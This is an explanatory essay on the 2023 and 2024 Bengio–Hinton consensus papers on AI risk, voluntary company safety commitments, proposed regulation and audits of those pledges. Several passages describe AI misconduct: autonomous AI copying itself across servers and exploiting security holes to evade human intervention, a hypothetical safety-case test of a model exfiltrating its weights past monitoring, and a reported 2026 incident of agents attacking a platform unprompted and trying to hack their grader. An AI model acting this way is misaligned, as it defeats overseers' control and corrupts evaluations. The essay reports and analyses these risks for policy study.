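# "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" and the case against leaving AI safety to the companies

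## What the paper asked for in 2023 and in 2024

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* is a short policy paper about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and what governments and companies should do about them. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 co-authors released it on 24 October 2023, a week before governments met for the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. They published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, online in *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before a second summit opened in Seoul. In both versions they ask governments to enforce safety standards for the most powerful AI systems, and ask big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

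Most of the authors are university researchers. Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao have each won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Stuart Russell is an author of the standard AI textbook, and Daniel Kahneman, who died before the *Science* version appeared, won the Nobel prize in economics. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and several professors at Chinese universities are also authors. Trevor Darrell of UC Berkeley joined for the 2024 version, bringing the total to 25. One co-author, commenting under the paper's web version, praised the mix of Western and Chinese academics and the fact that there was "no participation from industry". The last point is slightly overstated. Pieter Abbeel was president of the robotics company Covariant, and according to the disclosures in the 2024 version, Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind and Anca Dragan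 took a post there after the authors had written the manuscript.

Two public statements about AI risk had already circulated in 2023 when "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" appeared in October. The first, in March, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The second, in May, placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Russell told TIME that by October governments had understood that the risks were real and were asking AI researchers what to do, and he presented the paper as an answer. The paper reports no experiment, and it is not an open letter, although TIME first called it one and then printed a correction.

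### The promises companies had already made

Frontier AI means the few most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the companies that build them. In the United States in 2023, those companies worked largely under voluntary self-governance, meaning they wrote or accepted safety rules that they could break or drop without legal penalty. The alternative is binding oversight, in which the law sets safety duties, a public authority or an auditor checks that companies meet them, and breaches carry penalties.

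The White House had brokered the best-known set of promises on 21 July 2023 and published the text as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm Jones Day, lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight pledges, including to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming), to guard the models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft, and to publish reports on what new models could and could not do. Pledges about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market. The text contains no penalties. An Associated Press report, carried by PBS as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), pointed out that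 nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House described the pledges as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

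Anthropic made more detailed promises that same month in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect on 19 September. It is an early frontier safety framework, meaning a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. It centres on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated safety measure if a model has a stated dangerous capability. One concerns autonomous replication, the ability of a model to keep itself running and gather resources without human help. If a model succeeds on half of a set of test tasks for early signs of this ability, Anthropic must protect the model's weights well enough that criminals are unlikely to steal them, and have experts red-team the model intensively before deploying it. Anthropic also promised to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities.

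OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later in 2023. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, three days before the *Science* paper, when Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced its framework in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. Anca Dragan also co-wrote the *Science* paper. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), all three frameworks tie security and deployment measures to capability thresholds in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

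### From fast progress to a case for regulation

Bengio and colleagues begin with how fast AI is advancing. In 2019 the language model GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten; four years later AI systems were writing software and advising on intellectual topics. Technology companies had the cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger, and AI was beginning to help with the programming that improves AI. The authors see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. They say people must take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform humans across many critical domains "within this decade or the next", though they do not forecast a date.

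"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" describes harms that grow as AI systems become more independent. Malicious people could use capable AI as a tool for mass manipulation, pervasive surveillance or large-scale crime. Autonomous AI, which can plan and act in pursuit of goals, creates further risks. Someone might deliberately give it a harmful goal, or a careful developer might do so by accident, because nobody knows how to align AI behaviour reliably with complex values. A sufficiently skilled system with a bad goal could copy itself across servers, acquire money and exploit security holes to avoid human intervention. Even without such a system, firms and armies that fear being outcompeted could cut back on human checks and hand over control themselves. The most extreme outcomes described are the irreversible loss of human control and possibly human extinction.

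"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" argued that if someone had built highly advanced autonomous AI in 2023, researchers would not have known how to make it safe or how to test whether it was. Even if they had known, governments would have lacked the institutions to enforce safe practice. The paper therefore called for both research and governance.

The argument needs rapid progress only to be a serious possibility, so it is hard to refute by pointing out that forecasts are uncertain. It also depends on a judgement, which the authors state outright in 2024, that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They don't estimate how bad either would be, so a reader who thinks early regulation is expensive has grounds to disagree.

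### The two lists of demands

The 2023 governance section runs to about a page. The *Science* version keeps nearly everything in it and makes most of the demands stricter.

| Subject | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Government insight | Model registration, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, monitoring of development and supercomputer use | The same, with registration covering data sets and a system's whole life cycle |
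| Testing | Access for regulators before deployment | Access for external auditors from the start of development |
| Safety standards | National and international standards that depend on a model's capabilities | The same principle, plus safety cases, with the burden of proof on developers |
| Timing | Institutions with authority to act swiftly | Also requirements that take effect automatically at capability milestones |
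| Liability | For harms that developers could reasonably foresee and prevent | Also for foreseeable harms from deploying powerful systems whose behaviour they cannot predict |
| Exceptionally capable future systems | Readiness to license development and to pause it | Also readiness to halt deployment and to restrict autonomy in key social roles |
| Companies, in the meantime | If-then commitments | If-then commitments, the best of which help regulators to set standards for all |

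Licensing here means that a company must get government permission before it develops or releases certain systems. In both versions, the authors reserve it for exceptionally capable future models and want regulators to spare small, predictable models and academic research. That restriction is relevant to the complaint, already being made in 2023, that licences would favour large firms.

The testing proposals changed more between 2023 and 2024 than a table shows. A regulator who receives a finished model shortly before launch can question it and observe what it does. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues want auditors on site with "white-box" access, which lets them inspect the model's inner workings. The auditors would also have the right to fine-tune the model, training it further to see which hidden abilities emerge.

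The authors also explain why testing is not enough. An evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but it cannot reliably show that the capability is missing, because a model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one or after further training. They also doubt that governments can build up the necessary expertise quickly. According to *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* paper, the US AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration. So in 2024 the authors would require developers to show that the danger stays within acceptable limits, whereas in 2023 they left it mainly to the regulator to find the danger.

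### How a safety case and an automatic trigger would work

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within set limits. Its claims have to be falsifiable. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already write safety cases. For AI, the developer would identify the hazards, describe the safeguards, argue that the system will not cross certain red lines, and model what could happen if something went wrong. The government would set the limits and employ experts and outside auditors to judge the argument.

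An automatic trigger is a rule that lawmakers write in advance to take effect when AI reaches a stated capability. Strict requirements come into force quickly if progress is fast and relax if it is slow.

The *Science* text has no worked example, but one can be built from Anthropic's replication test. Suppose a law bars the sale of any model that passes half of the test's tasks until a regulator has accepted a safety case for it. A developer's new model passes 20% of the tasks, so it needs no safety case. Its successor passes 55%, and the requirement applies at once, with no new vote in parliament. The developer must then argue, say, that the model cannot copy its weights out of the company's data centre and that monitoring would catch an attempt. It submits records of trials in which red teams told the model to copy its weights out. An auditor repeats the trials with a fine-tuned version.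 If that version gets its weights out unnoticed, a central claim is false and the model stays off the market. If the regulator accepts the case and the claim later proves false in use, the developer is liable.

A safety case for a weak model would be short, since the developer could mostly point to what the model is unable to do. According to the paper, this makes safety cases politically viable among people who disagree about how far AI will advance, because anyone who expects little progress should also expect light paperwork.

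The design is awkward because its trigger depends on capability tests, which the authors concede miss things. They therefore demand large safety margins, so in the example a prudent legislator would set the line well below 50%. Nobody can yet say precisely how far below.

### Voluntary promises as a stopgap

The example is structured like Anthropic's own policy, but the two differ in who sets the thresholds and who can change them. Anthropic wrote its own thresholds and announced from the start that it would revise them. Companies do revise these documents. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, reworked its framework in September 2025 and added a new class of capability level in April 2026.

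The main text of the 2023 paper hardly criticises this arrangement directly. It warns that without enforced standards companies may cut corners on safety, like manufacturers who release waste into rivers to save money, and it asks for if-then commitments "to bridge the time until regulations are in place". It only implies that promises alone are not enough. A BetaKit news report from that week, *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations*, says the authors believe company scaling policies cannot replace government regulation. The paper itself does not say this, so the claim probably comes from the policy supplement released alongside it. Miotti and Wasil (2023) were blunter that month, calling voluntary commitments an "inappropriate and insufficient" response in *Taking control*.

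By May 2024, Bengio and colleagues had made the criticism explicit, listing "often voluntary adherence" among the limitations of existing governance. They added that it is not enough to make companies report the results of "voluntary or underspecified" evaluations shortly before deployment. Russell went further in the University of Oxford press release, saying that the paper calls for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

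Even so, the 2024 version again asked companies for if-then commitments as a bridge until regulations were complete. It said these commitments should be detailed and open to independent scrutiny.

The next day 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, promised something close to what the paper had asked for. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AGORA archived as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each company would name thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the number of signatories later reached 20. The commitments are voluntary and set no penalty for breaking them. Bengio welcomed them in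 the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

Some people who wrote the companies' rules took a similar view. Paul Christiano, who was developing the idea of responsible scaling policies when Anthropic adopted it, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that "voluntary action by companies isn't enough". In *The case for targeted regulation*, Anthropic described its policy as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

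### In what sense this was a consensus

Both versions are labelled a "consensus paper". The consensus is among the signatories, who came from several countries and had not all backed the year's earlier statements. Abbeel, for example, had signed neither of those, and told TIME that he preferred this paper's cautiously optimistic tone. The label does not mean that AI researchers in general agree, and the 2024 abstract refers to "a lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them.

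Evidence of wider agreement comes from other sources. TIME observed that the recommendations were not new and closely matched the most popular policies in a May 2023 survey of experts. This is almost certainly the survey that Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, which Bengio and colleagues cite. Schuett's team, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 92 experts, and 51 replied. About half the respondents (25) worked at "AGI labs", companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind that build or aim to build AI matching humans across most cognitive tasks. All the respondents were asked to rate 50 statements about what such labs should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

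On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice. Agreement reached 98% for risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, safety restrictions on use, and red-teaming. Several of these are in the paper, so TIME's comparison is well supported for testing and auditing.

Support was weaker for practices that involve the state. Registering large training runs with a government body beforehand scored 1.1, and notifying the state before deployment scored 0.9, compared with an average of 1.39 across all 50 practices. Lab employees rated notification 0.5 and academics rated it 1.5, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant.

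The high percentages also need some discounting. Schuett and colleagues chose the experts themselves, largely from people already working on AI safety and governance, and they suspect that abstract wording increased agreement. Audits, for example, are easier to favour before anyone has specified who pays, what the auditor may see and what follows from a bad result. In *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, published in 2025, two reviewers rated the work highly but raised both problems. All 50 statements concerned what labs *should* do, and an expert could agree with every one and still want companies to adopt the practices voluntarily. The survey therefore supports the practices on the paper's list but provides very little support for the demand that governments make them compulsory.

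## The argument from competition and other industries, and the objections to it

Bengio and colleagues argue that companies should be compelled to do safety work because competition discourages it. A company that holds back a model for three months of extra testing loses sales and market share to its rivals. If it skips the testing and the model then helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage. So even well-meaning managers will do less safety work than the public would want.

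Bengio and colleagues made this point in 2023 with their river comparison. In 2024 they dropped the comparison and described the dilemma more directly, saying that until research makes AI reliably safe, developers must either risk creating unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who will take that risk. Neither version models or measures this competition.

### Two companies and a penalty

In the example below, which is not from the paper, companies A and B each choose whether to be careful or to cut corners. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

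| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by cutting corners. A does better by cutting corners either way, and B faces the same choice. So both cut corners and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were careful.

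A law could change these payoffs by imposing a penalty of 2 for cutting corners. Against a careful rival, cutting corners would then bring 2, while care would still bring 3. Against a rival who cuts corners, cutting corners would bring 0 and care would bring 1. Care would be the better choice either way, so both companies would get 3 and neither would pay the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would work if it were certain. But if audits catch only half of the offenders, a penalty of 2 averages 1 and gives the companies no reason to prefer care, so the effect of a fine depends on how many offenders the audits catch.

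The table leaves out the public, who suffer when a company cuts corners even if it has no rivals. A pact between A and B could end their race without addressing that harm. The two problems also differ politically, because a company trapped in a race has a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind everyone, while a polluter without competitors does not.

The model could fail in several ways. Customers and staff might reward caution, and if that reward were worth more than 1, careful developers would win without any law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes this force is strong and calls it the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in it. Amodei has a stake in this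 account. The mechanism also requires a practice that outsiders can see, and a customer can't easily tell that a developer skipped a month of testing.

Repeated competition could also help. Suppose each company stays careful only as long as the other does. Cutting corners then gains one point now and loses one in every later round, so a company that values each round at least half as much as the one before it will stay careful. This fails if the companies can't observe each other, or if one of them thinks its next model will decide the race. Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without government support.

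The penalty also doesn't affect a rival outside the law's jurisdiction. If that rival always cuts corners, the law lowers the domestic company's payoff from 2 to 1. This is why Bengio and colleagues want national institutions that can broker international agreements.

Companies do sometimes choose caution even when it puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this a very substantial delay, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So the simple model underestimates the caution of at least one company. But Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race that autumn, and a six-week delay is easier for a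 leader to accept than for a company in third place.

### Medicines, aircraft and nuclear power

Bengio and colleagues also cite medicines, finance and nuclear energy as evidence that society needs oversight and uses it effectively. In 2024 they added that AI differs from all of these because it can act autonomously, progress explosively, behave adversarially and do irreversible damage.

Medicines are the best precedent for putting the burden of proof on the developer. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The testing is harder to copy, because a clinical trial gives a fixed substance to patients with a particular disease and records what happens to them, whereas people use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks and often modify it after release. Drug approval is also slow. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*,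 an essay from June 2026, that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system, and seven years before that essay the leading language model was GPT-2.

Aviation safety relies heavily on learning from accidents. Investigators find the cause of a crash, and regulators make airlines fix the fleet. That approach suits small AI incidents, but not an irreversible loss of control. Aviation also shows that binding oversight can weaken when the regulator relies on the company it oversees. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Safety cases similarly depend on the developer's knowledge, which Bengio and colleagues count as an advantage but which is also their main weakness.

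Nuclear power is the industry closest to frontier AI in the scale of the feared accident and the small number of operators. But engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve will fail and use such estimates to calculate the risk for the whole plant. Nobody can do this for a large neural network. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" says that people can so far test these networks only by trial and error.

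The list of industries is also selective. Finance is a strange example of effective oversight, given the 2008 financial crisis. And the fact that some regulated industries are fairly safe doesn't show how safe they would have been under voluntary rules.

The chemical industry offers a better test. Its American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care a few years after the 1984 Bhopal disaster. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but at first the programme had no outside verification or real sanctions. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used federal data on toxic releases to compare members with chemical companies that had not joined, and found that members improved more slowly. Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison is weaker than an experiment, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea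 that joining made them cleaner. The lesson for AI is that a promise without checks can improve a company's reputation while changing little else. A similar comparison would be harder to make for AI, which has no equivalent of the federal release data and very few frontier companies.

The nuclear operators did better. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect and grade each plant, and chief executives see the grades in front of their peers. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits INPO with a large improvement in safety. The utilities knew that another serious accident anywhere could put all of them out of business, and AI companies may come to feel the same way. But most utilities were regional monopolies that lost no customers to a less careful plant, so the temptation in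 the two-company example hardly existed. INPO also had a federal regulator behind it that could close a plant. Its record is good evidence that an industry body can add to binding oversight, but not that it can replace it.

### Would licensing protect the big companies?

The objection that drew the sharpest replies in 2023 was regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they were meant to restrain. TIME reported that some unnamed developers and commentators raised this objection to the paper's licensing proposal, warning that large companies could afford to get a licence and small ones could not.

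The better-known critics spoke the following week and addressed the wider debate. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said in a newspaper interview that big technology companies were lying about some AI risks to bring about strict regulation and shut down competition. He added in his newsletter, as VentureBeat reported, that his greatest fear was that lobbyists would use overhyped risks to win rules that suppress open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, addressed Hinton, Bengio and Russell by name, but not their paper. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he told them that their "fear-mongering" gave ammunition to corporate lobbyists. Futurism quotes him accusing the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Meta was giving away its own models at the time, so it also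 had a stake in the argument.

Bengio told TIME that the licensing objection was "completely false", because only companies building the largest and most capable models would need a licence. That answers the objection for start-ups building small products, but not for mid-sized companies trying to reach the frontier or for anyone who wants to release a frontier model openly, which was the main worry for Ng and LeCun.

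Russell called the charge "utter nonsense on stilts", pointing out that sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies do, yet tens of thousands of cafés and restaurants open every year. New businesses can therefore still enter a regulated industry. But a hygiene certificate is cheap and its rules are settled, so the comparison is weak evidence about a licence that might require months of expert argument.

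Replying to Ng's claim about motives, Hinton wrote, "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). This is a good answer for Hinton himself, and it fits a paper written mostly by academics. But it doesn't answer the claim as it applies to the companies, or address LeCun's point that sincere scientists can be useful to lobbyists. LeCun had conceded that some technology leaders were genuinely worried.

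Bengio also told TIME that the concern should instead be a different kind of capture, in which companies influence legislation until it is too weak. A law captured this way might well have loose standards and company-friendly auditors. The paper's demands for public expertise and on-site access are partly a defence against this.

### Present harms

LeCun also said that hypothetical dangers divert attention from real ones such as the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). In March 2023, before the paper appeared, Timnit Gebru, founder of the research institute DAIR, and three co-authors had made a similar complaint about the letter calling for a six-month pause. They also wanted regulation, and asked for laws to make companies disclose their training data.

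Bengio and colleagues reply that this is "not a question of either/or", because present and future harms often share mechanisms and solutions. This argument is convincing for incident reports, whistleblower protection and liability, but weaker for the strictest measures on the list. A program that discriminates between job applicants may be the kind of small, predictable model that they want regulators to spare, in which case licensing frontier models would do nothing about it.

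Researchers can test whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments in which some people read about existential risk. Those readers worried more about it, and no less about immediate harms. The experiments measured public opinion, though, and talk of extinction could still crowd out other concerns in a legislature, where time is scarcer.

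### Thin evidence and a single chokepoint

The most developed case against measures such as licensing comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, as fast as people and organisations can change. They class licences to build or distribute powerful AI as "nonproliferation", an attempt to limit who can have the technology, and expect it to fail as the knowledge spreads. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the many defences society already has, such as software security and disease surveillance. A May 2026 essay on the Institute's site calls nonproliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". Downes quotes another objection from the same side, that such interventions restrict people on the basis of anticipated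 rather than demonstrated harms.

The two camps disagree less than their labels suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency and incident reporting, which are also on the paper's list. The main difference is over urgency. Bengio and colleagues say humanity is "not on track" to handle the risks well, whereas Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, says "we're on track" on catastrophic risks, with work still to do.

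David Krueger, a co-author of the 2023 paper, answered the demand for more evidence in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), written with Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They argue that companies hold much of the evidence, and that industries such as tobacco used calls for proof to delay regulation. They therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules. This is a strong argument for registration and audits, but it doesn't by itself justify requiring a licence.

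Bengio answers a related objection in his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Some critics compare worrying about AI catastrophe to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. Bengio replies that the probability of catastrophe is not tiny, so ordinary caution is enough to justify action. Readers who think the probability is much lower will not accept his premise.

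Events have since weakened the objection about evidence. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei cites the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. He had earlier accepted part of the objection. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he argues that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the main risks while adding pointless paperwork, and that the risks are now "clearly here". He and Bengio and colleagues therefore disagree about timing. Their automatic triggers would have postponed the burden of an early law, but its drafters would still have had to guess which capabilities to test for.

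None of this answers the worry about a single chokepoint. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) described advanced AI as transformative and still called resilience the most neglected defence. A government could regulate AI companies and also build resilience, and the 2024 paper calls for research on resilience.

### The companies ask for rules

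By mid-2026 the heads of the three companies that LeCun accused were all asking for oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared their proposals in July. Amodei wanted an agency like the FAA that could, from its first day, block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, whose reviews would start as voluntary and could become compulsory. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

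Amodei went further in November. His outline for a law covers risk assessment, auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies and limits on how fast AI may be used to build better AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he would also let the government block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested that companies should prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. This is close to the paper's combination of safety cases and capability milestones.

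David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Sacks wrote that "big labs can absorb" its fixed costs but the makers of small custom models cannot. In September Sacks had told Amodei to go ahead and slow down without anyone's permission, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said safety was the companies' responsibility. In the two-company example, this amounts to telling each company to choose care and hope the other does too.

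Companies' calls for regulation don't settle the argument, because companies stuck in a race and companies that want to keep newcomers out would both want a rule that binds their rivals. The content of the proposals is more informative. A company trying to protect itself would probably want a weak federal law that overrides the states and shields it from lawsuits. In the passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei instead wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for careless harm even when they comply. That counts against the cynical reading, though the fixed costs would still exist.

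Who writes the regulations is a separate problem. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom but objects to the leading company steering the response. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that the industry does not need to capture regulations it created. Hinton's answer from 2023 no longer addresses this objection, because the people now drafting proposals have not left their companies.

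Sacks also makes a fair point about scope. In October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that some ideas in an Anthropic-drafted bill could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he objected that it covered every model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Estimates in the 2024 paper support his objection. If chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective each year, the price of a training run that size falls by over four-fifths in five years, and many more firms can afford one. The threshold can also miss capable models. If algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, after three years a developer can get the same performance with about a sixteenth of the computing and stay below the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore needs regular revision, or a test of capability alongside it.

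### What the new laws require

Amodei fairly describes the three American state laws on frontier AI as transparency laws. The trade publication The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, set out the main duties these laws impose. The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws.

| Law | Main duties for frontier developers | Missing from the paper's list |
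|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Outside audits, approval before release |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Register, publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Outside audits, approval before release |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Approval before release |
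| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Notify the European Commission, test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Licences, compulsory outside audits, military systems |

None of these laws requires a developer to convince a regulator that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. That requirement was the main change Bengio and colleagues made in 2024. EU law comes closest to the rest of their list. Its strictest duties apply by default above 10²⁵ operations, which is a crude automatic trigger, and the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model.

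New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This answers much of the capture objection, because a start-up with $20 million in sales would be exempt. The exemption is also written into statute, whereas Bengio could offer only an assurance. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory could avoid the law's requirements by training a frontier model before it has many customers, or by giving the model away. New York also doesn't license developers, so its threshold doesn't show that a licensing system would spare smaller firms.

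The penalties are small: New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the law covers. In the two-company example, a penalty works only if it exceeds what a company gains by skimping on safety, and being a month ahead of a rival is probably worth far more than $1 million to a frontier developer. California can also fine a large developer for breaking the framework it published, which gives a voluntary promise some legal force, although the company still writes the framework and can change it.

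## What audits and case histories show about voluntary commitments

California's fines for breaking a published framework help only if the framework contains real promises. Two groups of researchers have audited what AI companies promised and what they did. Their results support Bengio and colleagues' complaint that voluntary governance is weak, although neither shows that a law would have worked better.

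### The White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that signed the pledges in 2023, plus Apple, which signed in July 2024. They broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only where documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

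In the seventh pledge, companies promise to empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children. Wang and colleagues assessed each promise with a separate question. To pass the first, a company had to name a trust and safety team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed that question but passed the other three, so it scored 75% on this pledge. Some points were easy to get. Meta passed on protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

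The average score over all 30 questions was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every risk named in the pledges. This is roughly what we would expect from the argument about competition. The average is a little too high because companies that make no audio or image models automatically passed most of the questions about watermarking.

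Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from insiders. (Elsewhere in the paper the average is 22.9%, but that must be a mistake. Five companies scored anything at all, and none passed more than two of the three questions, so the average can't be above 21%.)

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company had kept a pledge, though it may still have done so. Only the pledge on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to publish security details that could help thieves. Some of the 11 companies hardly develop models of their own and so had few weights to guard. The scoring also involved a lot of judgment. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 76% of them, compared with about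 half if they had scored at random. They settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

The audit is better evidence about the pledges than about the companies. More than a year after most of the companies had signed, an outsider still couldn't tell whether a typical company had kept its word or whether the pledges had changed anything. OpenAI, for example, might have red-teamed its models anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they have done about it and what they would have done without it.

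### What the safety frameworks promise

A company could keep every promise in its safety framework and still be careless if it had promised very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) therefore scored the text of 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Phrases like "we may consider" earned lower marks than firm promises. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

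One criterion is whether the company defines how much risk it will accept. The limit could be a number of deaths for biological risks or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. All 12 companies scored below 25% on this criterion. They tended to write that risks must not be "severe" or must stay "acceptable", which is too vague to check a model against.

The science is young, but that explains only part of the low scores. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the median was 20% and the copying company would score 75%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, which is routine in banking. All 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.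 Companies did better at setting out who decides whether a model may go ahead and on what basis, with ten scoring at least 50%.

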